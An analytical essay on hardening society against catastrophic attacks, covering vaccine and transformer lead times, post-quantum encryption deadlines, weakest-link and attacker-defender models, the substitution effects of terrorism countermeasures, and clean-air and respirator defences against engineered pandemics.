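The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 governments backed in 2021, aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The plan would save time mainly by doing the slow work before a threat appears. Scientists would develop and test prototype vaccines for each dangerous family of viruses, and trial sites and factories would stay on standby.

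Even so, the 100 days end before most people have had an injection. An outbreak that doubled every week would grow about 20,000-fold in that time. Masks, clean air or some other protection that works against an unknown virus would have to hold it back until then.

### Transformers

Large power transformers, some of which weigh several hundred tonnes, raise or lower the voltage of electricity, and a grid can't work without them. The technology is old and designing a new unit is a small part of the job, but buyers wait years for delivery. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait in the United States in 2025 at 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, and at 144 weeks for the units that connect power stations to the grid.

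In the early 2010s the US Department of Energy put the wait for a transformer at 5 to 16 months. Transformers haven't become much harder to make since then, but demand has grown faster than factory space, skilled labour and the supply of a special steel for the core, so a buyer spends most of the wait in a queue. New factories will help, but they take years to build. In 2025 Hitachi Energy announced a plant in Virginia that should open in 2028.

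The manufacturer then tests the finished transformer, which takes days or weeks, and a specialist carrier moves it by ship, railway or road. A spare in a depot only has to be transported and installed, which is why Ukraine's stocks of equipment mattered so much. Saboteurs who destroyed dozens of transformers in a country without spares could cause shortages lasting years. But spares are useful only if they fit, and utilities often order transformers to their own specifications.

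### Encryption

Nobody has yet built a quantum computer large enough to break RSA and similar systems, but messages sent today are at risk because an attacker can record encrypted data and decrypt it later if one is built. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later".

The cryptographer Michele Mosca turned this into a rule that resembles the two clocks. Some data will be exposed if the time it must stay secret plus the time needed to replace the encryption exceeds the time until a quantum computer arrives. For example, a hospital's medical records might need to stay secret for 10 years, with replacement taking 8 years and the computer arriving in 12. Everything the hospital sends from year 2 to year 8 would then be at risk, even though it finishes the replacement four years before the computer exists.

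The American standards agency NIST took about eight years just to design encryption standards meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. This included a six-year competition in which researchers tried to break each other's proposals, according to FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks*. NIST published the first three standards in August 2024. Software and hardware makers then have to build them into products, and organisations have to find every place where they use the old methods. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that earlier changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years from the standard to full use.

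NIST's road map of October 2026 allows less than that. The most sensitive federal systems must use quantum-resistant methods for agreeing on secret keys by the end of 2030, and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. After 2030 NIST will "deprecate" the vulnerable methods. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) explains that this lets owners keep using them if they accept the risk. After 2035 NIST's standards will forbid them. In its report, NIST says the deadlines "leave little margin". The same month, the US Government Accountability Office found that agencies had not prepared adequately, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026).

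Progress is very uneven. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, says that 73 per cent of the human traffic reaching its network already has quantum-resistant encryption (Coin Insider, *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*). A few companies can update most browsers and many websites at once. But the chips that check whether a device's built-in software is genuine may be impossible to update, in which case the owner has to buy new hardware (MeriTalk, *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*).

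Then, within a few days, AI research upset the schedule. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of NIST's three new standards. An unreleased Claude model had found a quantum algorithm that solves certain "structured" lattice problems much faster than earlier methods when the problems are very large. A panel of 21 cryptographers found that, at the sizes used in practice, the new attack needs more computing power than the old ones, which are already impractical. The panel warned that improvements could change this. Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices and raised its confidence in unstructured ones, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026).

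Two days later the White House cyber office, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency said discoveries by AI companies affected the encryption now in use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat and did not say what the discoveries were. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has said the discoveries are separate from the lattice papers, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

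On 3 December, in the *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026), NIST reaffirmed its confidence in the new standards, asked organisations to move faster, and promised to retire the old methods earlier. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST gave no revised dates. The 2030 and 2035 deadlines therefore still stood, but five weeks after finalising its road map, NIST was planning to replace parts of it.

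It still makes sense to replace the old systems, which a quantum computer could break far more easily than lattice-based ones, but the new defence may itself need replacing. NIST had already published advice on this in *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025). "Crypto agility" means being able to change an algorithm without disrupting the systems that depend on it. An organisation that builds in this ability once can respond faster to every later surprise. It can also run old and new methods together, so that an attacker has to break both.

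### Which stages can AI shorten?

The table sets the three cases side by side.

| Stage | Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine | Large power transformer | Quantum-resistant encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 days, after years of research | A small part of the order | About 6 years of competition |
| Testing | 8 months in people | Days or weeks in the factory | During the competition, then 2 years to final standards |
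| Production | Began before the trial results | About 2.5 years, mostly queueing | Under way since 2024 |
| Installation | Over a year to reach half the world | Weeks or months | Deadlines from 2030 to 2035 |
| Use | People must accept an injection | Works once connected | Both ends must support it |

AI is most useful in the first row, but two of the three cases there have little time left to save. If AI had designed Moderna's vaccine instantly, it would have saved two days. AI could save much more time on encryption, because people come to trust a system after years of failed attacks, and AI can attempt attacks much faster than people can. It could also help organisations find old encryption in their software and rewrite the code.

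Forethought expects AI to speed up mathematics, computing and simulation most, and fields that need slow or expensive experiments much less. The immune response to a vaccine takes weeks, whether a person or an AI designed the vaccine. Factories need machines, power and permits. Even the well-funded AI industry, which is in a hurry, takes about two years to build one of its largest data centres, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

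Some of these delays come from rules, which governments can change. In an emergency, regulators can review data as it arrives, and planners can approve a factory in days. Doctors could test a vaccine in weeks instead of months by deliberately infecting volunteers, but only if people agreed to it and the disease was not too dangerous. People must also agree to take the finished vaccine, and millions refused the Covid vaccine even though it was free.

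Technology that lets attackers build new weapons quickly should also help defenders build defences faster. Defenders will often get the best models first, and an advance in robotics that makes attack drones cheaper should also make interceptor drones cheaper.

If AI speeds up design equally for attackers and defenders, the gap between a weapon being ready and the defence being in place doesn't shrink. Suppose work on both starts at the same time. The weapon takes 10 months to design and 2 to make, while the defence takes 10 months to design and 38 to produce and install. AI that makes design ten times faster cuts the weapon from 12 months to 3 and the defence from 48 to 39. Society is still exposed for 36 months, and it has nine months less warning. The gap shrinks only if defenders get the AI earlier or if AI speeds up production and installation too.

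The reply is most convincing when attacker and defender both need factories. It is weakest for pathogens, because a virus copies itself and spreads without anyone's consent, while every dose of vaccine has to be manufactured and then given by a nurse to someone willing to take it. Software is in between, since a fix is quick to copy but slow to install. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites a critic of open models who says that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

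Toner would not expect adaptation to be enough if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. She also says a new technique might make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

### Making adaptation routine

Preparing for one threat at a time is slow, so some researchers want society to get better at preparing in general. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. It divides the path to harm into use, initial harm and wider impact, and places one kind of measure before each.

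A terrorist group might use AI to attack a power grid through its computers. "Avoidance" makes the attempt harder or riskier, for instance by helping countries track down and prosecute the group. "Defence" makes the attack fail once it is under way, for instance with software that finds and repairs flaws. "Remedy" limits the harm after the grid goes down, with backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the network. Defence and remedy are both forms of hardening, while avoidance overlaps with controls because it often means acting on the attackers.

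Bernardi and colleagues then describe a cycle in which a society assesses the risks, chooses a response, carries it out and measures the results, which feed into the next assessment. They call a society resilient if it is good at going round this cycle, which is a broader meaning than keeping a system running after an attack. The framework doesn't specify how fast the cycle can go, but one of their examples is that Britain took decades to reduce smoking after the danger was widely understood. Britain also greatly reduced pedestrian deaths. The usual obstacles are that people don't share an understanding of the problem, institutions lack money or skill, and countries fail to coordinate. More computing power would not directly solve any of these.

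### Paying before anything has happened

Early work is the cheapest way to shorten exposure, but it is hard to fund. If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year and would cost $500 billion, a defence that halves the damage is worth $2.5 billion a year on average. But there is a 90 per cent chance that the disaster does not happen in the next ten years, in which case a politician who spent $25 billion on the defence over that time would have no reduction in damage to point to.

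Voters also give governments little reason to spend on preparation. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Climate policy has a similar bias against preparation. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that adaptation gets 27 per cent of climate finance, with most of the rest going to cutting emissions.

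Private companies have little reason to develop a vaccine for a disease that has disappeared, because nobody would buy it. By 2016, a team in Texas led by Peter Hotez had a vaccine against SARS, a close relative of Covid-19, almost ready for human trials. But the outbreak had ended more than a decade earlier, and the team could not find the money to continue. Governments can give companies a reason to invest by promising to buy a product before it exists, as they did in 2020, though this is harder to do when there is no emergency.

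Staff cuts also slow routine work. An official at NIST told CyberScoop that the agency's testing queue for encryption products would be in much better shape if it had not recently lost staff. Such cuts save little money and delay the build-out of everything in the queue.

Protection is easier to fund when it also has an everyday use, as with Finnish shelters that double as car parks. A spare transformer can cost several million dollars and may sit unused in a depot for decades, so a utility will usually buy one only if its regulator lets it charge customers for it.

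## Must the defender cover every avenue of attack?

Premise 4 of the case for hardening is that protection can cover every avenue of attack that could lead to catastrophe. The usual objection is that the defender has to close every opening, because an attacker needs only one. For example, a country with plenty of spare transformers can recover quickly from sabotage of its power grid, but the spares do nothing against a virus, and an attacker who knows about them may choose the virus.

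If the defender must close every avenue of attack, a high chance of closing each one can still leave a low chance of closing them all. Suppose the defender has a 95 per cent chance of closing each avenue, independently of the others. With ten avenues, the chance of closing them all is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 per cent. With fifty, it is about 8 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of closing all fifty, the defender would need about a 99.8 per cent chance of closing each one.

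Those figures give the chance that an opening exists, but the attacker still has to find it. An attacker who picked one of the fifty avenues at random and could try only once would succeed 5 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for one who could check all fifty before striking. The objection is therefore much more serious when attackers can scout widely or keep trying than when a group knows only one method.

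### The lowest stretch of wall

The economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed a version of this problem in 1983 for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to pay. Contributions to a public good usually add up, but in what Hirshleifer called the weakest-link case, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides. His example was a low-lying island where each citizen maintains one stretch of the sea wall, and the flood comes over the lowest stretch however high the others are.

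This gives people on the island a surprisingly good reason to do their share, because a neighbour's high wall can't make up for their own low one. When contributions add up instead, each person is tempted to leave the work to others. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the theory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, and the results strongly supported it.

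Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the idea to computer security and finds that the party with the least to gain for its money sets the level of protection for everyone. The size of the group makes no difference if all its members are identical. But when protection costs some members more than others, a larger group is more likely to include somebody who finds it very expensive, so the system becomes less reliable as the group grows. A rich country may therefore gain more by paying for a poor country's disease laboratory than by improving its own.

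Varian also adds an attacker to the model. Each side compares the cost of effort with what it stands to gain. If that cost is lower for the defender relative to the stakes, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter it. If it is lower for the attacker, the defender has to do everything it can and still faces attacks. The people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual would value success so highly that they would accept almost any cost, so in this model they don't give up, although they can still run out of money.

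### Which targets can a defender leave open?

Unlike the many defenders on Hirshleifer's island, a government has to protect many places from one budget. The political scientist Robert Powell studied this problem in two papers. In *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell 2009), the defender spends its money first, and the attacker then chooses where to strike. The defender does best by making the attacker's best option as unattractive as possible. It spends on the most attractive target until that target is no more attractive than the next one, then spends on both, and so on down the list.

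In a simple example, an attacker values a port at 100, an airport at 60 and a stadium at 20. An attack on an unprotected site always succeeds, and each $1 million spent on a site cuts the chance of success there by 10 percentage points. A defender with $12 million should spend $7 million on the port and $5 million on the airport, which leaves the attacker with an expected gain of 30 at either one. The defender should spend nothing on the stadium, because the attacker would gain only 20 there even if it were unprotected.

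So a defender can sensibly leave some avenues open, but the further it wants to reduce the attacker's best option, the fewer it can leave open. In the example, cutting that option from 30 to 20 costs about another $2.7 million, while cutting it from 20 to 10 costs about $7.7 million, because the stadium now needs protection too.

Premise 4 concerns only catastrophe, so it excludes many targets. A society can survive the loss of a stadium, terrible as that would be. There are countless ways to kill a dozen people and probably far fewer to kill a billion, though nobody knows how many. Similarly, a paper that Schneier (2008) summarised on his security blog argues that protection makes sense only when it is feasible for a whole class of targets and losing one of them would have very large consequences.

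*Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007), the earlier of the two papers, also covers defences that protect every site at once, such as border security and intelligence. In the example above, suppose $1 million of border security would stop one attacker in ten, whatever the target. That would lower the attacker's best option from 30 to 27. Extra guards at the port and airport would do the same for $800,000, so the border security isn't worth buying. But if there were fifty such airports, the guards would cost about $25 million, while the border security would still cost $1 million.

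### What hijackers did after metal detectors

American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and airports elsewhere did the same. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) examined whether terrorists gave up or switched to other kinds of attack. They used quarterly counts of each type of transnational terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. Their statistical model predicted the count for each type from recent counts of that type and the others, so it could detect a rise in kidnappings that accompanied a fall in hijackings. They then estimated how much each count changed once the detectors were in place.

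Hijackings fell, but other hostage-taking and assassinations rose. *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11* (Gaibulloev and Sandler, 2019) gives figures from a later version of the analysis. The detectors cut hijackings by just over 12 a quarter. Other hostage-taking rose by about four a quarter at first and by just over five in the longer run, so it replaced fewer than half of the prevented hijackings. But attacks that killed or injured people rose by about 9 a quarter at first and by about 12 in the longer run. Hijackings in that period caused few casualties, but some of the attacks that replaced them were much bloodier.

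Similarly, stronger walls and gates at embassies reduced the number of sieges, but terrorists assassinated more diplomats outside the grounds. Over several decades, as governments and then businesses protected themselves better, terrorists shifted their attacks to ordinary people. By 1999, transnational attacks on private citizens since 1968 had come to outnumber those on officials.

The statistical evidence for substitution is decent but narrower than it looks. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database, reports a pooled analysis of five studies of airport security. The analysis found about six fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per period, with no significant change in the total. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they are far from independent. Other changes at about the same time also make it harder to isolate the effect of metal detectors.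 In February 1973, for example, the United States and Cuba agreed to return or prosecute hijackers.

There is more agreement that the detectors reduced hijacking itself. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, found that new attempts became less likely when metal detectors and police at checkpoints made capture more certain. Substitution is not inevitable. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, cite a long line of crime research in which protecting one target often also reduced crime against others.

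Attackers who switch weapons defeat a defence against catastrophe only if they can find another weapon on the same scale. The metal detectors blocked a kind of attack that seldom killed anyone, so the alternatives could easily be worse. A defence against engineered plagues would block a far deadlier kind. If it drove a group to use a lorry bomb instead, hundreds of people might die, but the defence would have prevented a catastrophe.

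Terrorists may also move on to another country. Gaibulloev and Sandler explain that each country has a reason to overspend on defences that send terrorists elsewhere, since its neighbours suffer the attacks instead. This is much less of a problem with contagious diseases, because an outbreak that starts in a poorly protected country can soon reach all the others.

### Six steps and twenty attempts

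The arithmetic can also favour the defender, because most serious attacks need several steps to go right, and blocking any one of them stops the attack. If an attack has six steps and each has a 70 per cent chance of working, the whole attack succeeds only about 12 per cent of the time.

Computer intruders often have to get past several defences. According to Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a hacker may have to communicate through a firewall, install software without alerting the antivirus program and then move data without triggering an alarm. One exception was the Heartbleed flaw, which became public in 2014. It was enough by itself to expose private data, because websites kept many users' information on servers that anyone could contact.

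Repeated attempts return the advantage to the attacker. If each attempt has a 12 per cent chance of success, twenty independent attempts have a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. Lohn notes that a failed attempt does a hacker little harm unless it reveals the methods or equipment behind it. If failure can also lead to arrest, the chance of success falls a great deal. The table assumes that a group makes up to twenty attempts and must stop if it is caught.

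| Chance of capture after each failure | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 92% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 21% |

Detection therefore makes every barrier more valuable, and the prospect of capture may deter some groups from trying. But arresting people is policing, which hardening was supposed to make less necessary. Arrests also work only against attackers who need more than one attempt. If twenty separate groups each try once, catching them after they fail doesn't reduce the chance that one succeeds, which is still 92 per cent.

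The attempts may not be independent, which helps the defender. Aum Shinrikyo's poor understanding of its organisms, for example, might have ruined a twentieth attempt just as it ruined the first. Suppose one of the six steps depends on a skill that a group has a 70 per cent chance of having, while the other five depend on luck each time. The group then has a 68 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts. If an AI reliably supplied the skill, the chance would rise to about 97 per cent.

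### When layers fail together

Defenders usually put several layers of defence in an attacker's way. If three layers each stop 90 per cent of attacks, and they fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets through. But the layers may share a weakness, such as an administrator's password that switches all of them off. If attackers can exploit it in 5 per cent of attacks, about one attack in twenty gets through, roughly fifty times as many. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly reduce that number.

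Lohn writes that computer systems come to share weaknesses when programmers copy the same faulty code into many products, or when many products rely on one component, as they did with the logging software Log4j. AI could make this worse if a few models write most of the world's code and repeat the same mistakes. It could also help, because defenders could ask AI for different designs, which is difficult to organise among human programmers.

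Shared causes have the opposite effect on separate avenues. If one agency looks after all fifty avenues in the first example and does its job properly 95 per cent of the time, all fifty are closed 95 per cent of the time instead of 8 per cent. But when the agency fails, all fifty are open at once.

Layers can also delay an attacker. A system can lock a user out after several wrong passwords or wait for a person to approve a large deletion. This inconveniences everybody, but it gives defenders a chance to notice an intruder. Some attacks, such as the release of a contagious virus, can't be reversed once they begin, so the delay has to come beforehand.

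### Does the cost of defence grow exponentially?

The essay against d/acc argues that defence costs grow exponentially, and attack costs only linearly, because attackers can concentrate on whatever defenders have neglected or cannot protect.

A town that has prepared for a flood and for a blackout doesn't normally have to buy a third defence for a flood during a blackout. As long as defences don't interfere with each other, the total cost is the sum of their separate costs, so twenty threats cost roughly twice as much to defend against as ten. If every combination of threats needed its own defence, the number of defences would grow exponentially, because ten threats can be combined in 1,023 ways and twenty in more than a million.

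The total cost grows somewhat faster than that, because each defence has to become more reliable as the number of avenues rises. Suppose the defender wants a 90 per cent chance of closing every avenue, and halving the chance of failure on any one of them always costs the same amount. Going from ten avenues to fifty then multiplies the total cost by a little under seven. If each halving instead doubled the total spent on that avenue, the cost would rise about 25-fold. In that case it would grow with the square of the number of avenues, which is steep but far slower than exponential growth.

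Simultaneous attacks support the essay's argument when the defences draw on the same limited resources. In the essay's example of two pandemics at once, the same factories and nurses have to provide vaccines for two new viruses. Preparing for two simultaneous attacks could take double the capacity, and preparing for three could take triple. This growth is linear, but it could still ruin the defender if each extra attack costs $1 million and the capacity to deal with it costs $1 billion. The essay's argument would be stronger if it rested on this cost-exchange ratio, which doesn't require exponential growth.

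Some attacks also make each other worse. A blackout during a pandemic could switch off hospital ventilators, for instance. Planners who wanted to check every pair among twenty threats would have 190 to consider. Most pairs would probably not call for new equipment, but in a few, planners could find that both defences depend on the power grid.

The essay's claim doesn't hold when one defence works against many threats. An offline backup lets a hospital restore its files after a ransomware attack, whichever of a thousand flaws the gang used, so its cost doesn't rise with the number of flaws. Cleaning indoor air can protect people from many airborne pathogens, including two released together. If four such barriers covered fifty avenues of attack, and each had a 95 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all four held would be 81 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for fifty separate barriers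 of the same reliability.

Some evidence suggests that shared defences can cost very little relative to their benefits. Gaibulloev and Sandler describe a surveillance system that the international police organisation INTERPOL set up after 2001 to help countries catch terrorists at their borders. Researchers estimated that each dollar spent on it returned between $40 and $200 in avoided deaths, injuries and damage, depending on what they assumed would have happened without it. However, the system works by identifying attackers, so it is closer to a control than to hardening.

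Even good shared barriers leave a 19 per cent chance of failure in the four-class example. They also don't protect against a catastrophic technology outside every class. One of the essay's candidates is mirror life, which might spread through soil and wildlife without infecting people through the air.

### Avenues nobody has thought of

On 11 September 2001 hijackers took over four airliners using small knives, which the rules then allowed on board, and flew three of them into buildings. Airport security had developed to deal with hijackers who wanted hostages to bargain with, and it was badly suited to stopping an attack that used the aircraft as a weapon. Passengers on the fourth plane learned by telephone what had happened to the others and fought back, and the plane crashed in a field before reaching its target.

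Airlines later strengthened cockpit doors, which now keep out hijackers with almost any hand weapon, including those not yet invented. But the doors also created a new avenue of attack. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight locked the captain out and crashed the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

Listing more methods of attack can't fully solve this problem. Lohn imagines a defender that has blocked a million methods, facing a weaker attacker that knows only a thousand but needs just one that the defender has missed. If the defender's list has a 99.9 per cent chance of including each method the attacker knows, and the chances are independent, there is still a 63 per cent chance that at least one is missing. But if the defender finds everything the attacker can find and more, the attacker has no unblocked method left. The defender would be in a much worse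 position against an AI that was better than any defender at finding unforeseen avenues.

General-purpose protection doesn't require a list of possible attacks, because it guards what people need or limits what any intruder could do. Some systems are safer if nobody connects them to the internet, and Lohn gives the nuclear arsenal as an example. Paper ballots and manual controls limit the damage from a computer attack, whichever flaw the attacker uses. People can lose this protection gradually without noticing. A car without a steering wheel cannot be driven manually, and people who never practise running a system by hand forget how.

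Emergency planners have a similar idea called the all-hazards approach, which is to look for protection that works in every type of emergency. This protection is useful even if nobody attacks. Powell, for example, considers public health spending, which helps against both bioterrorism and natural outbreaks. But Zhuang and Bier (2007) point out that the all-hazards approach concentrates on emergency response more than prevention and doesn't explicitly account for how a terrorist would react. This matters because a terrorist, unlike a hurricane, might look for the town with the weakest defences.

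Preparing for recovery can greatly reduce the danger from unknown avenues of attack. Suppose there are five, and attackers have a 10 per cent chance of discovering and successfully using each one. The chance of at least one successful attack is 41 per cent, and spending on known avenues would not lower it. If food stocks, backup power and spare hospital capacity kept four out of five successful attacks from becoming catastrophes, the chance of a catastrophe would fall to about 10 per cent.

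But recovery needs survivors who can do the work, and usually help from somewhere that escaped the attack. Ukraine could repair its grid partly because its allies sent equipment. If an attack hit every country at once, nobody would have equipment to spare. Some damage may also continue after the attack. For example, an organism could establish itself in the soil and keep destroying crops. A year's supply of food would then give people a year to find a way to stop it or to grow food without that soil.

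## How far could defences against engineered pandemics go?

To cause a pandemic, a respiratory virus, natural or engineered, has to keep spreading from one person's airway to another's, so protection that blocks this route works even against viruses nobody has seen before. *The four pillars*, an essay on catastrophic biological risks, argues that the airway is the body's weakest point because lungs have a large surface, people can't stop breathing for long, and air is harder to sterilise than water, food and surfaces. Rich countries have largely eliminated waterborne epidemics but still have respiratory pandemics.

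### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists measure spread by the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person passes the disease to. R0 is its value when nobody is immune or takes precautions. R0 was about 3 for the original Covid-19 virus and is usually estimated at 12 to 18 for measles.

If R is 2, one case leads to two, then four, and after ten rounds of infection to more than a thousand. Any value below 1 eventually ends an outbreak. If R is 0.8, a thousand cases lead to 800, then 640, and the total, including the first thousand, is 1,000 / (1 − 0.8), or 5,000. It would take about 31 rounds to get from a thousand cases to less than one, or five months if each round lasts five days.

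Imperfect protection is much more useful against a disease than against missiles, because an outbreak dies out once each case infects fewer than one other person on average. A shield that stops 90 per cent of missiles still lets a tenth of the damage through. Stopping 90 per cent of transmission of a virus with an R0 of 3 lowers R to 0.3, so a thousand cases lead to only about 430 more in total.

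Protection that leaves R above 1 does much less. A virus with an R of 2 would still infect about 80 per cent of a population with no immunity if nothing else changed. It would take longer, which matters if a vaccine is on the way.

### Is attack cheaper?

*Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), by researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, concludes that biology now favours the attacker, according to the summary in Stephen Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025). The researchers found four advantages for the attacker. Pathogens multiply by themselves, while people have to design, test and make each vaccine. Attack costs less than defence. An attacker can pick one of over 1,500 known human pathogens, or a modified one, while the defender has to prepare for all of them. An attacker can also fail repeatedly, while one failure of defence could be a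 global catastrophe.

The defender's one advantage is better access to money, laboratories and open science, since attackers have to work in secret. Turner warns that this advantage could shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper. According to *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also sees an asymmetry in biology but thinks future technology could conceivably shift it towards defence.

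In Turner's summary, making a pathogen costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and staff cost billions. At $300,000 and $3 billion, for example, the ratio is 1:10,000. This exaggerates the attacker's advantage because it compares one successful attempt with a whole system of defence. If only one attempt in a hundred worked, each success would cost an average of $30 million.

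The comparison also depends heavily on the type of defence. A second virus needs a second vaccine, which costs the defender billions again, but it adds almost nothing to the cost of clean air. Clean air is also already in place when the outbreak starts, and it doesn't matter which of the 1,500 pathogens the attacker chose. Three of the four asymmetries are therefore mostly arguments against relying on medicines. Turner recommends investing in defences that work against many pathogens, including disinfection of air and surfaces.

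The biologist Kevin Esvelt proposed a plan along these lines in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022). He expected that thousands of people would gain the ability to release new pandemic viruses, and that vaccines would come too late to stop a pandemic started deliberately. "Delay" meant controls, such as a treaty against experiments to identify pandemic viruses, legal liability for laboratories and screening of DNA orders. "Detect" meant sequencing genetic material from the environment to find any new threat. "Defend" meant good respirators for essential workers and lights that disinfect the air. Esvelt wanted the controls mainly to give people time to build the systems for detection and defence.

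### Cleaning the air

There are three main ways to clean indoor air. Ventilation replaces it with outdoor air, filters trap the particles that carry pathogens, and ultraviolet light damages the pathogens so they can't infect anyone. Engineers compare these methods in equivalent air changes per hour. In an hour, one equivalent air change removes or inactivates about 63 per cent of the airborne pathogens in a room, if nobody adds more.

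When an infected person keeps breathing out virus in a room, its concentration in the air settles at a level inversely proportional to the total rate of removal. Cutting the concentration to a quarter takes three more air changes an hour in a room that has one, but twelve more in a room that already has four.

Some of the best results come from schools. A 2022 study of more than 10,000 classrooms in the Italian region of Marche, led by the engineer Giorgio Buonanno, found about 74 per cent fewer Covid-19 infections in classrooms with mechanical ventilation. However, only about 3 per cent of the classrooms had it, and those schools may have differed in other ways.

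William Wells and his colleagues got a similar figure much earlier, by installing ultraviolet lamps in the upper part of classrooms near Philadelphia. In a measles epidemic in 1941, about 13 per cent of the susceptible children in classrooms with lamps caught the disease, compared with about 54 per cent in those without. Later trials elsewhere were disappointing. In one, many of the children travelled together on school buses, which had no lamps.

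Ordinary germicidal ultraviolet light can hurt people's skin and eyes, so it has to shine above their heads or inside a sealed unit. Far-ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of around 222 nanometres, barely penetrates the outer layer of dead skin or the film of tears on the eye, so lamps can shine it through an occupied room. In a room-sized test chamber in Britain, it was as effective against an airborne bacterium as 184 air changes an hour. In a room in New York where people were cleaning mouse cages, it cut infectious airborne virus by 99.8 per cent.

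Those are reductions in pathogens, and nobody has yet shown that far-ultraviolet light reduces illness by a comparable amount. A recent trial tested the older kind of lamp in the shared areas of Australian care homes. The main analysis, published in 2025, found no significant effect on respiratory infections, although a second analysis found a fall of about 12 per cent over the whole study. Residents also catch infections in bedrooms and from the staff who help them wash and eat.

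Filters are the cheapest of these to install quickly. One team built a unit from a household fan and ordinary filters for about $70, and it delivered around 1,200 cubic metres of clean air an hour. In 2023 American health officials began recommending at least five equivalent air changes an hour, and engineers published a standard for controlling infectious particles, but most buildings don't have to follow either. Far-ultraviolet lamps cost hundreds of dollars or more and are still rare. They also produce a little ozone, which is harmful to breathe, so rooms with the lamps need some ventilation.

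### Respirators for the people who keep things running

*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) tries to calculate how much protection the United States would need in a very bad pandemic. The scenario is a new airborne virus that kills everyone it infects, and the paper assumes that the government and the public respond almost perfectly. Everyone stays home except about 16 million vital workers, who keep food, power, water and medical care going. A vaccine reaches the whole population 130 days after the first death. The aim is to keep at least half of the vital workers uninfected until then.

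Patel and colleagues assume that cases would double every 3.43 days even under a strict lockdown, as they did in China's Hubei province after the lockdown of January 2020. At that rate, infections would spread from one worker to half the vital workforce in 79 days. If a thousand workers were infected at the start, it would take about 45 days, and the vaccine would arrive much too late in either case.

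The workers would therefore need physical protection. Three things reduce the amount of virus a worker inhales: the worker's own respirator, the respirators of infected colleagues, and cleaner air. Their effects multiply, so the requirement takes the form

inward protection × outward protection × air changes per hour ≥ 100,000.

The figure of 100,000 comes from deliberately severe assumptions: each infectious person sheds 10,000 units of virus an hour, a single unit is enough to infect, and the worker might spend 100 hours in a crowded space or 1,000 hours in a less crowded one.

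Reusable rubber half-masks, known as elastomeric respirators, can meet this. In simulated work, some models reduced the particles a wearer inhaled by a factor of 200 on average. If the masks filter exhaled air equally well, they reduce the particles passing from one wearer to another by a factor of 200 × 200, or 40,000, and 2.5 air changes an hour are enough. If they didn't filter exhaled air, the room would need 500 air changes an hour, so this filtering is essential. Before 2020, every major model had an unfiltered exhalation valve, but several now don't.

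Buying 16 million of these respirators within a year would cost about $800 million, and 10 million portable air filters for the workplaces would cost about $1 billion. The total of $1.8 billion is a little over $5 per American. Spreading the purchases over three to five years would halve both prices. At the lower price of $25, a respirator for everyone in the country would cost about $8.5 billion, or roughly 1 per cent of a year's military spending.

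Economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. A thousandth of that would pay for the $1.8 billion stockpile for more than 40 years if everything in it were replaced every five years. Mask filters typically last two to five years in storage, so some filters would need replacing sooner.

Patel and colleagues found no evidence that the United States has enough of either item. The national stockpile ran a pilot programme for the respirators in 2021, but public information doesn't show whether it kept any.

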